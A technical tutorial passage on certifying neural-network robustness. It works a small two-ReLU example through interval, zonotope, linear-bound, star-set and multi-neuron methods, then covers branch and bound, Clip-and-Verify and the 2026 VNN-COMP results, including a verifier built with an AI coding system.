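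In the small network, x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], so z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2]. The two ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2], and their sum y lies in [0, 4]. The true maximum of y is 2, but the upper bound of 4 is much too loose to prove that y stays below 2.5. For y to reach 4, z1 and z2 would both have to be 2, but z1 is 2 only at (1, 1), where z2 is 0. The intervals don't capture how z1 and z2 are related, so they can't rule this combination out.

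The error tends to grow with depth. The width of z's interval is the sum of the input intervals' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If z has 200 inputs with equally wide intervals and every weight has absolute value 0.1, z's interval is 20 times as wide as each input's. The true range usually grows much less, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

### Zonotopes

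A zonotope keeps track of some of these dependencies. It describes each neuron as

v = c0 + c1·e1 + … + cm·em

where e1 to em are variables that range freely over [−1, 1] and that all neurons share. The range of v is c0 plus or minus the sum of the sizes of the other coefficients. An affine layer simply combines the coefficients, without any loss of precision. In the small network x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2.

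ReLU leaves the expression alone if l ≥ 0 and replaces it by 0 if u ≤ 0. An unstable ReLU, with l negative and u positive, has a bent graph, which no zonotope can match. The standard rule encloses the graph in a parallelogram between two lines of slope λ = u/(u − l):

a = λ·z + η + η·e_new, with η = u·(1 − λ)/2.

The new variable e_new moves the output between the bottom and the top of the parallelogram. For z1 and z2, λ and η are both 0.5, which gives

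- a1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3
- a2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4
- y = a1 + a2 = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

The variable e2 cancels, and y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound is better than the 4 from intervals, but still above 2.5. The lower bound is worse than before because the parallelogram extends below zero, even though a ReLU output cannot be negative. A tool can run both domains and keep the better bound on each side, which gives [0, 3] here.

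This rule comes from DeepZ, a tool that Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). DeepZ has similar rules for tanh and sigmoid, two smooth activation functions. The paper reports a verification accuracy of 97% on one large network.

### Linear bounds and back-substitution

A parallelogram has to have parallel sides, even where the ReLU would allow a better fit. DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced, drops this restriction. For each neuron it stores one linear expression that is never larger than the neuron's value and one that is never smaller, both in terms of earlier neurons, plus numerical bounds l and u. For an unstable ReLU the two expressions are

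α·z ≤ a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

Any α from 0 to 1 is valid. DeepPoly takes 0 if u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise, whichever encloses the smaller area.

To bound a neuron, DeepPoly replaces each variable in its expression by the bound for that variable, working back layer by layer until only the inputs remain. This is back-substitution. In the small network it runs as follows:

1. y = a1 + a2
2. a1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 and a2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1, so y ≤ 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 2
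3. z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, so y ≤ x1 + 2
4. x1 ≤ 1, so y ≤ 3

If we had put in the numbers at step 1, using 2 for both a1 and a2, the answer would have been 4. The order matters because x2 can cancel only while it is still a variable. When a variable has a negative coefficient, we use the opposite bound. For example, to get an upper bound on a1 − a2, we use the upper expression for a1 and the lower expression for a2.

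Singh and colleagues take the small network a step further, and their extension shows why the final check should also use back-substitution. They add a second hidden layer with inputs a1 + a2 and a1 − a2, and two output scores:

- s1 = ReLU(a1 + a2) + ReLU(a1 − a2) + 1
- s2 = ReLU(a1 − a2)

The analysis puts s1 in [1, 5.5] and s2 in [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that s1 is always larger. If we treat the difference s1 − s2 as one more neuron and substitute backwards, the shared term ReLU(a1 − a2) cancels and the difference lies in [1, 4]. Since the difference is always positive, the network assigns every input in the square to the first class.

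Ehlers's triangle has two lower edges, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, but DeepPoly keeps only one. Keeping both would give a sum of p ReLU outputs up to 2ᵖ possible lower expressions after a single substitution. Because DeepPoly keeps one, the work for each neuron is proportional to n²·L, where n is the size of the largest layer and L is the number of layers. The computation for each neuron doesn't depend on the results for others in its layer, so a graphics processor can handle a layer's neurons in parallel.

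CROWN, another method from 2018, also propagates linear bounds, and its descendants choose the slope α more carefully. In the small network, using the same α for both ReLUs gives y ≥ α·(z1 + z2) = 2α·x1, which can be as low as −2α. So α = 0 gives the exact lower bound of 0, and α = 1 gives −2. On a larger network, the best slope for one neuron depends on the other slopes and on the output in question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a description of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which adjusts the bounds of the hidden layers and the output together by gradient ascent. Every setting of the slopes gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop adjusting at any time. In the small network, however, the upper bound on y does not depend on α, so adjusting the slopes cannot lower it below 3.

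### Star sets

Like a zonotope, a star set has a centre and shared variables, but linear inequalities connect the variables instead of each one ranging freely over [−1, 1]. Albarghouthi presents this form as a way of writing convex polyhedra, which are shapes with any number of flat faces. An affine layer combines the coefficients as before and leaves the inequalities unchanged. An unstable ReLU adds a new variable a and the inequalities for all three edges of Ehlers's triangle, so the star set keeps the whole triangle without forcing edges to be parallel or dropping a lower edge. However, computing a single bound now requires solving a linear program, whereas a zonotope needs one addition per coefficient. An exact version cuts the star in two at z = 0 and applies the correct linear piece to each half, but the number of stars can then double with every unstable ReLU.

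For the small network, the linear program is the one from Ehlers's relaxation. Its maximum is again 3, reached for instance at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and a1 = a2 = 1.5. So the most precise of the four domains gives the same upper bound as linear bounds and zonotopes.

### The limit of treating neurons separately

The triangle is already the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a ReLU over [−2, 2], so a different choice of lines would not have helped. The problem is that each of the two triangles is drawn without regard to the other. At the input (1, 0), z1 and z2 are both 1, and so are the true outputs of the two ReLUs, but the relaxation allows 1.5 for each. This is a weighted average of two extreme points, with weight 1/4 on the point where z is −2 and the output is 0, and weight 3/4 on the point where z and the output are both 2. Each average is valid for one ReLU alone, but when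 z1 is at either extreme, z2 is 0, so the two neurons never reach their extremes together.

Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier. Ehlers's tool got past it in the small network by adding the negated property and recomputing the ranges of z1 and z2, which made the triangles smaller. On deeper networks, the same method may not shrink them enough.

A multi-neuron relaxation encloses several ReLUs jointly. As x1 and x2 vary over the square, the pair (z1, z2) covers a tilted square with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), on which |z1| + |z2| is at most 2. A ReLU never returns more than the absolute value of its input, so

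a1 + a2 ≤ |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2.

This inequality is linear in a1 and a2 and belongs to the joint relaxation, but no relaxation of either ReLU alone can contain it. Once we add it, the linear program gives the exact bound y ≤ 2, which proves the property.

*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains the general version, k-ReLU, which treats groups of k neurons jointly and can be added to any method that works with bounds on the inputs of the ReLUs. In one comparison, k-ReLU certified 506 regions around images, while RefineZono, a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately, certified 316. The primer also reports that relaxing three ReLUs at a time gave output regions with volumes seven and nine orders of magnitude smaller than DeepPoly's. Much more modest reductions in side length can produce such differences. For a classifier with ten scores,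 making each side of the output region five times shorter makes its volume almost ten million times smaller.

Larger groups do not remove the barrier altogether, because multi-neuron relaxations are also incomplete for general ReLU networks (*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, 2024). For example, a network might have a single input x in [−1, 1] and two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x). At least one of them is always 0, but the smallest convex region that contains all the pairs (h1, h2) is a triangle that includes (0.5, 0.5). If the next layer computes the smaller of the two as h1 − ReLU(h1 − h2), its true output is always 0, but a layer-by-layer analysis can't exclude 0.5.

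The same work gives two ways to make multi-neuron relaxations complete. The first is to add a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs to the network, which would not make single-neuron relaxations complete. The second is to divide the input set into convex pieces and analyse each one, which takes more pieces with single-neuron relaxations. Most current tools use some form of splitting, which the next section covers.

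### AI2 and symbolic propagation

AI2, Gehr and colleagues' tool, was the first to apply these ideas to networks of realistic size. It handles an unstable ReLU with a rule that predates the parallelogram. It cuts the shape into a part with z ≥ 0 and a part with z < 0, applies the matching linear piece of the ReLU to each, and encloses the two results in a single new shape. To lose less precision in that last step, AI2 can keep several zonotopes at once, up to a fixed number (Gehr and colleagues tried numbers from 2 to 128).

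They tested it on classifiers for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The property was robustness to brightening, in which every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ may take any value between its own and 1, and the other pixels stay fixed. For an image of an 8 with 84 such pixels at δ = 0.085, this allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images in 64-bit arithmetic. They chose ten images from each collection and six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085, giving 60 properties per collection.

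AI2 proved properties of this kind for convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. On fully connected networks with at least 1,200 neurons, it took a few minutes, while Reluplex took hours. These times are not directly comparable, because Reluplex is a complete method and AI2 can finish without an answer. AI2 proved substantially more properties with zonotopes than with boxes, and it proved stronger properties with several zonotopes at once than with one. Brightening is a milder test than max-norm perturbation with the same δ, because it can change only pixels that are already bright.

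Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, went on to exploit the stable ReLUs. (Gros and his co-authors cite this paper with Li as first author.) Their method stores the value of a neuron that is certain to be active as a linear expression in earlier variables, and the value of one that is certain to be inactive as 0. Only an unstable neuron gets a fresh variable, which ranges from 0 to the neuron's upper bound.

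On the full square, this leaves the small network's bound on y = s1 + s2 at [0, 4], because both ReLUs are unstable. On the smaller box from the previous section, with x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5], both z1 and z2 lie in [0, 1.5]. Plain intervals put y in [0, 3], while the symbolic expression simplifies to y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which gives the exact range [1, 2].

They used the same brightening property on MNIST networks with up to 12,412 hidden neurons. For one image and δ = 0.6, these are the bounds they obtained on the score for the digit 7:

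| Hidden layers × neurons | Intervals | Zonotopes | Intervals with symbolic propagation | Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | −24.6 to 17.8 | −13.1 to 5.5 | −6.8 to −0.5 | −5.7 to −2.1 |
| 6 × 100 | −1,200 to 1,144 | −933 to 887 | −386 to 366 | −14.5 to −1.4 |
| 6 × 200 | −3,669 to 4,052 | −2,805 to 3,096 | −1,035 to 1,149 | −112 to 121 |
| 9 × 200 | −206,814 to 231,106 | −189,630 to 211,903 | −70,992 to 79,330 | no result in an hour |

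On the smallest network, symbolic propagation gives bounds nearly as tight as those from Planet, Ehlers's tool, which solves linear programs. On the largest, its bounds are almost three times tighter than interval bounds but still too loose to be useful. The method works well only when few neurons are unstable, and at δ = 0.6 too many are. For another image and the 6 × 200 network, intervals could fix the phase of 472 of the 1,200 neurons at δ = 0.1, and symbolic propagation could fix 1,176. At δ = 0.6, symbolic propagation could fix only 250.

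Yang, Liu and colleagues also prove that intervals with symbolic propagation are more precise than zonotopes alone when the network is fully connected and the inputs form a box. They assume a zonotope rule that discards all relations among unstable neurons. DeepZ's parallelogram keeps some of these relations, which is why the zonotope bound for the small network was 3 rather than 4.

Better bounds also help the complete methods. Yang, Liu and colleagues supplied their bounds to Reluplex for the 25 local-robustness questions that Katz and colleagues had asked about one ACAS Xu network. Computing the bounds took less than a second per question, and the total time fell from 9.16 hours to 1.41 hours, although one question took 45 seconds instead of 39. On another question, Reluplex reported a counterexample without the bounds and a proof with them. These answers contradict each other, and Yang,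 Liu and colleagues warn that Reluplex relies on a solver that makes rounding errors.

A related line of work abstracts the network instead of the set of inputs. In *Abstract Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) merge groups of neurons and replace each weight with a set of possible weights, so that the smaller network's possible outputs include every output the original can produce.

### Training networks for tight bounds

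The methods so far take the network as given, but one can also train a network so that a particular method gives tight bounds on it. This is called certified training.

Ordinary training runs the network on an example, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Certified training uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's scores over a box of inputs around the example, then computes the loss from the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for the others. The interval rules consist of additions, multiplications and maxima, so the usual training algorithm can differentiate through them. When this loss is small enough, the correct class scores highest even in the worst case, and the interval calculation proves that the network classifies every input in the box correctly.

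These networks are easier to verify because training penalises the causes of loose bounds. It shrinks large weights, which widen the intervals, and makes more ReLUs stable, since those that can switch phase inside the box add slack. It also discourages two neurons from depending on the same input in opposite ways, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the cancellation.

That last effect also shows where accuracy gets lost. With x1 fixed at 0, the small network computes

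ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2) = |x2|.

For x2 in [−1, 1], the true range is 0 to 1, but the interval bound is 0 to 2. Deleting the second neuron makes the interval bound exact but makes the network wrong for every negative x2. Certified training balances this kind of lost accuracy against tighter bounds. Training for a larger δ sacrifices more accuracy, and on difficult tasks the resulting networks classify noticeably fewer ordinary inputs correctly than conventionally trained networks.

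Gehr and colleagues found early on that training can matter as much as the verifier. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attacks a network by adding a particular noise pattern, multiplied by a strength ε, to an image. With ε = 0.3, it made an ordinary network classify a 0 as a 9. On a network trained with a defence against attacks, AI2 proved that no ε from 0 to 0.3 could change the decision for the same image. The proof covers only a single line of images because FGSM changes the image in one direction.

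Singh and colleagues expect that systems that train networks with zonotopes on graphics processors would produce more robust networks if they used DeepPoly's tighter rules. But certified training has not made verification trivial. One VNN-COMP benchmark in 2026 was called "challenging certified training".

### Sigmoid, softmax and attention

A ReLU is linear on either side of its bend, so it can be split into two linear cases. Other operations curve everywhere and can't be split into a finite number of linear cases. Abstract interpretation can still bound them, given straight lines that stay above the curve for the upper bound and below it for the lower bound.

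For an S-shaped function g such as sigmoid or tanh on an interval [l, u] that contains 0, DeepPoly uses the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends. The line with this slope through the left end stays below the curve, and the parallel line through the right end stays above it. If the interval lies entirely on one side of 0, the curve bends in only one direction, so the straight line between its end points can be one of the two bounds. Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several neurons, is simpler. If one neuron is certain to be the largest, DeepPoly copies its value. Otherwise it uses the value of the neuron with the highest lower bound as the lower bound, and the highest of the neurons' upper bounds as a constant upper bound.

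Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many image classifiers, need more than this. Their attention layers compute a score for each part of the input, turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and output a weighted average. The function that produces the weights is softmax. With two scores s1 and s2, the first weight is

p1 = 1/(1 + exp(s2 − s1)).

With two scores, the first softmax weight, p1, is a sigmoid of the difference s1 − s2. If both scores lie in [−1, 1], the difference lies in [−2, 2] and each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If the two values to be averaged are both 1, the average is 1 whatever the weights are. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and gives a range from 0.24 to 1.76. A domain that can express p1 + p2 = 1 gives the exact answer, so a good rule for softmax has to preserve this relation as well as bound each weight.

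The scores themselves are another difficulty. An affine layer multiplies a neuron by a fixed weight, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If q lies in [lq, uq] and k in [lk, uk], then (q − lq)·(k − lk) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

q·k ≥ lq·k + lk·q − lq·lk.

The other three combinations of end points give one more lower bound and two upper bounds. These are the best linear bounds if q and k vary independently, but in a transformer they usually don't. In the extreme case, q and k are the same quantity x in [−1, 1], so the product is x² and never negative, but both lower bounds are −1 at x = 0. Each attention layer loosens the bounds in this way, and the following layers widen them further.

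Tools in 2026 can nevertheless process whole transformers. According to the tool description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the library behind α,β-CROWN propagates linear bounds through transformers, recurrent networks, functions such as tanh, sigmoid, sine and cosine, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Its developers entered it in every benchmark of the 2026 competition, including one from 2023 with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and apply attention to them.

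## Combining bounds with case splitting, and what today's tools solve

A linear relaxation quickly shows that the small network's output is at most 3, but the property needs 2.5 and the true maximum is 2. Fixing the phase of every ReLU gives the exact maximum, but the number of cases can double with each ReLU. Branch and bound combines the two methods and splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose:

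1. Bound the output over the whole input set. If the bound proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, split the problem into two cases. One way is to pick an unstable ReLU and treat z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately.
3. Bound each case. Discard every case whose bound proves the property, and split the others again.
4. Answer that the property holds when no case is left, or that it fails as soon as some input turns out to be a counterexample.

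For the small network and the property that y is at most 2.5, the search looks like this:

| Case | Upper expression for y | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| whole square | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |

As in the Reluplex search, the case z1 ≤ 0 closes without deciding the phase of the second ReLU. If z1 ≥ 0, a1 is exactly z1, but the triangle relaxation for a2 is still too loose, and the bound stays at 3. Splitting on the second ReLU removes this slack. The three closed cases cover the whole square, and each has a bound of 2, so the property holds.

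With two ReLUs, this takes almost as much work as checking all four patterns. In a larger network, though, settling a case after a few splits can avoid checking an enormous number of patterns separately.

A verifier can also use the bounds to choose inputs to test. In the case z1 ≥ 0, the upper expression reaches 3 at (1, 1), where the network returns 2. If the limit were 1.5, running the network on this input would reveal a violation and end the search.

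The number of cases the search needs depends on which ReLUs it splits. The upper line of the triangle is −l·u/(u − l) above the bend of the ReLU. This height is 1 for a range of [−2, 2] but less than 0.1 for [−0.1, 2], so splitting the second ReLU gains little. Good splitting rules favour ReLUs with tall triangles and a strong influence on the output.

### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also cut the box of inputs in half. If we halve the square at x1 = 0, both z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 1] on the left side. The triangles shrink, and their upper lines add up to (2·x1 + 4)/3, which is at most 4/3. On the right side the bound is 8/3, just above the limit. Halving that side again at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so three boxes are enough to prove the property. Cutting at x2 = 0 first would have been worse, because both halves would have a bound of 8/3.

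Halving an input's range can narrow the ranges of neurons in every layer, whatever their activation function. This works well when there are few inputs. ACAS Xu has five, and halving the range of each four times gives about a million boxes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so halving the range of each just once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, and halving the range of only one input hardly changes the bounds. Tools therefore usually split ReLUs when they verify image classifiers. PyRAT, for example, splits inputs for small networks and ReLUs for larger ones.

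Input splitting also has difficulty proving properties that hold with no margin. The small network satisfies y ≤ 2, as the three ReLU cases above prove. But every box with a corner at (1, 1), however small, contains inputs with z2 on both sides of 0. The second ReLU therefore remains unstable in that box, and the slack from its triangle keeps the bound slightly above 2.

For a curved activation function such as sigmoid, a verifier can split a neuron's range at some point s, into z ≤ s and z ≥ s, because straight lines fit a shorter piece of the curve more closely.

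### Slopes, multipliers and cutting planes

The tool α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026, bounds each case by back-substitution. This is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. The α in its name stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower lines described in the previous section, and the β for multipliers that bring the split constraints into the calculation.

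A split fixes the phase of a ReLU and also rules out some inputs. In the case z1 ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns z1, and if we choose slope 0 for the second, we get y ≥ x1 + x2. The smallest value of x1 + x2 on the square is −2, at (−1, −1), but z1 is −2 there, so this input is outside the case. If we ignore the constraint z1 ≥ 0, we get a lower bound of −2, which is worse than the bound of 0 we had before the split.

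A linear program would take the constraint into account but would need more time. β-CROWN, the part of the tool that handles splits, uses a multiplier instead. Since z1 is never negative in this case, we can subtract β·z1 from the lower expression for any β ≥ 0 and still have a valid lower bound:

y ≥ x1 + x2 − β·(x1 + x2) = (1 − β)·(x1 + x2)

On the whole square, the right-hand side is at least −2·|1 − β|. For β = 1 this is 0, the exact minimum. A poor choice of β gives a looser bound, but still a valid one. Each split has its own multiplier, and the tool adjusts the multipliers step by step to improve the bound.

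Cutting planes tighten the relaxation itself by adding linear inequalities that hold for every real behaviour of the network but remove part of the relaxation. The joint constraint a1 + a2 ≤ 2 from the previous section is an example, and adding it means the small network needs no splits. α,β-CROWN has two cutting-plane methods. GCP-CROWN can take its inequalities from a mixed-integer solver, and BICCOS derives them from cases that branch and bound has already closed.

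*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared verification with and without cutting planes for one CIFAR-10 network. Without them, β-CROWN verified 42% of the images. With them, GCP-CROWN verified 47.5% and BICCOS 48%, and no method could have verified more than 53%. The average time per verified image rose from 4 seconds with β-CROWN to about 10 with GCP-CROWN and 9 with BICCOS.

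For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem, together with its bounds on the hidden neurons, to a mixed-integer solver.

### Clip-and-Verify

The size of each triangle depends on the bounds for the hidden neurons. In principle, β-CROWN can improve these bounds after every split, but a network usually has far more hidden neurons than outputs, so implementations compute the hidden neurons' bounds once at the start and keep them fixed. Zhou and colleagues give an example with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. Recomputing all the bounds can take 10 seconds per case, while their method of updating them takes 0.3 seconds.

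Clip-and-Verify reuses linear expressions that the verifier has already computed. On the whole square, the small network satisfies y ≤ x1 + 2. This bound proves the property only where x1 ≤ 0.5, which leaves the strip with x1 between 0.5 and 1. Ehlers's tool gets the same strip by adding the negated property. The triangles are smaller on this strip and give y ≤ 2.4, which proves the property without any splits.

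In this example the remaining inputs happen to form a box. In general, a constraint cuts the box at an angle, and Clip-and-Verify handles this in two ways.

**Relaxed clipping** encloses the remaining input region in the smallest possible box. To find the new limit for one input, it sets each of the others to the end of its range that restricts this input least, then solves the constraint for this input. A split constraint such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 doesn't shrink the full square, because the triangle it leaves still touches all four sides. But if the verifier first halves the square at x2 = 0, the constraint forces x1 to be at least 0 in the lower half, so clipping removes half of that box. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues split first and clip afterwards.

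**Complete clipping** bounds each neuron over the exact remaining region. Suppose a neuron computes 2·x1 + x2. Its minimum on the square is −3, but under the constraint x1 + x2 ≥ 0 it is −1. We can find the second value with a multiplier again:

2·x1 + x2 − β·(x1 + x2) ≥ −|2 − β| − |1 − β|

The right-hand side consists of straight pieces that meet at β = 1 and β = 2, where the coefficient of one input becomes 0. Its maximum is at one of these breakpoints or at β = 0, so the verifier can sort them and pick the best without a general linear-programming solver. If there are several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, one round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to ten iterations, and the bounds were about equally accurate.

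They then counted how many subproblems, meaning cases that branch and bound had to examine, each version needed on three benchmarks with input splitting:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Relaxed clipping after the split | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers (lsnc) | 142.3 million | 92.4 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million |
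| Databases and video streaming (nn4sys) | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million |

Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% on the first benchmark, 79% on the second and 52% on the third. But it takes longer on each subproblem, and on nn4sys it was slower overall, taking 2,846 seconds compared with 1,166 for relaxed clipping after the split.

Clipping made the biggest difference on proofs about quadrotor drone controllers, where each proof covers a large range of physical states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN finished neither of two such proofs within the three-day limit. With relaxed clipping, it finished one in 58 hours. With complete clipping, it finished the same one in 22 hours, after 1.1 billion subproblems, and the other in 29 hours.

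Clipping brought smaller gains with ReLU splitting. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark, it raised the number of properties proved from 119 to 126 for β-CROWN and from 121 to 131 for BICCOS, out of at most 168. For vision transformers, it raised the share of verified images only from 59% to 61%, but cut the average time per image from 22 seconds to 11.

### An SMT solver that computes bounds

NeuralSAT, the clause-learning tool from the section on SMT, uses nearly the same algorithm but is based on SMT solving. Its SAT solver chooses the phase of a ReLU, which amounts to a split, and its theory solver computes bounds for the resulting case.

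On the small network, such a solver would look for y > 2.5 and might start by making z1 inactive. The theory solver finds that y is then at most 2, which is a contradiction, so z1 must be active. With z1 active, the bound on y is 3, which doesn't rule out y > 2.5. The solver then tries z2 active and z2 inactive, and y is at most 2 in both cases. It returns "unsatisfiable" after ruling out the same three cases as branch and bound.

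The main remaining difference is that plain branch and bound forgets a case once it is closed, while a SAT solver records the reason as a clause and uses it to avoid other cases. BICCOS gives branch and bound a similar memory. Suppose a closed case had ReLU i active and ReLU j inactive. The corresponding clause is "i is inactive or j is active". If bᵢ and bⱼ are the phase variables from the mixed-integer encoding, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive, the clause becomes

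(1 − bᵢ) + bⱼ ≥ 1, or simply bᵢ ≤ bⱼ.

This is a linear inequality, so the verifier can use it as a cutting plane when it bounds the remaining cases.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP offers the broadest comparison of these tools. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and the organisers ran them on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Ladner and colleagues report 24 benchmarks in the regular track and 6 in the extended track, with 3,618 instances in all. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. The year before, Kaulen and colleagues reported 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

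A tool receives 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. Speed earns no bonus. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the chance of being right is above 15/16, or about 94%. For each benchmark, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100, and a negative total counts as 0. Without this rescaling, a benchmark with 1,080 text-classification instances would outweigh a controller benchmark with 12.

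These are the results of the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400 and there were 3,373 instances:

| Place | Tool | Main method | Score | Solved | Wrong or missing a valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, splitting, cutting planes | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | vibecheck | mixture of methods with splitting | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes with splitting | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
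| 4 | NeuralSAT | clause learning with bounds | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | zonotopes with splitting | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | linear bounds with splitting | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | star sets, zonotopes, boxes | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | bounds with splitting | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
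| 11 | nnenum | star sets | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | sampling and local search | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | intervals with input splitting | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner solved 94% of the instances. In the extended track it received full credit on all six benchmarks.

Penalties strongly affected the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the text-classification benchmark but scored 0 on it because of 86 penalties. If these had not lowered its score, it would have finished third, ahead of PyRAT. Agate's 955 penalties came partly from a late bug, since fixed by its developer, that produced invalid counterexamples.

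The scoring still rewards some guesses. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near those with the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers nevertheless counted 204 of them as correct, so SobolBox's score is not a count of proofs. On one benchmark of networks with two inputs, it solved all 32 instances.

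ACT's top result on the vision transformers also calls for caution. ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while no other tool proved more than α,β-CROWN's 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, so an incorrect "holds" would probably go unnoticed there. ACT received penalties on two other benchmarks. Its 200 answers may all be true, but the competition gives little evidence that ACT's calculations prove them.

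### An AI-written verifier and a minimal one

The second-placed tool, vibecheck, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding system, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", which means describing a program and letting an AI system write it. Vibecheck combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, slope optimisation and mixed-integer programming with a branch-and-bound procedure for graphics processors that Wehbe and Bak think may be new.

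Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which a larger team had developed over years of research, and received no penalties in the regular track. Wehbe and Bak were already experienced, however. Bak created nnenum and is one of the competition's organisers, and most of vibecheck's methods were already in the literature. The result shows that experts with an AI coding system can now turn published methods into a competitive verifier in months, but not how well the coding system would do without such experts. The updated nnenum, from the same two researchers and a third, came eleventh, though it used no graphics processor.

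SuperSimple, by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, measures how much a tool can do without branch and bound. It first looks for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that most harms the desired output and moves it back into the allowed set whenever it leaves. If it finds none, SuperSimple computes linear bounds, first with fixed slopes and then with optimised ones. If neither proves the property, it returns "unknown".

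This was enough to find 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the winner, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. So a simple attack finds most of the counterexamples that the best tool finds, and the additional methods help mainly with proofs.

### Which benchmarks remain hard

The table gives the percentage of instances solved in each benchmark of the regular track. A dash means the results list no solved instance.

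| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 100 | 100 | 49.5 |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 12 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (Collins RUL) | 62 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Sheared digits (dist-shift) | 72 | 100 | 100 | 84.7 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 60 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Stability of a drone controller (LSNC-ReLU) | 80 | 100 | 100 | – |
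| Malware classification (MalBeWare) | 150 | 100 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Databases and video streaming (NN4Sys) | 194 | 100 | 94.8 | 13.4 |
| Networks rewritten to be harder (ReluSplitter) | 120 | 100 | 100 | 43.3 |
| Text classification (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 100 | 100 | 76.2 |
| Logic puzzles (SAT ReLU) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Two-level lattice networks (TLL) | 32 | 100 | 100 | – |
| ImageNet classifier (VGG16) | 18 | 100 | 88.9 | – |
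| Indoor images from a moving camera (MetaRoom) | 100 | 99 | 99 | – |
| Power grids (ML4ACOPF) | 69 | 98.6 | 95.7 | 24.6 |
| Hidden counterexamples (SoundnessBench) | 60 | 98.3 | 88.3 | 18.3 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 21 | 95.2 | 95.2 | – |
| Object detection (YOLO) | 72 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 11.1 |
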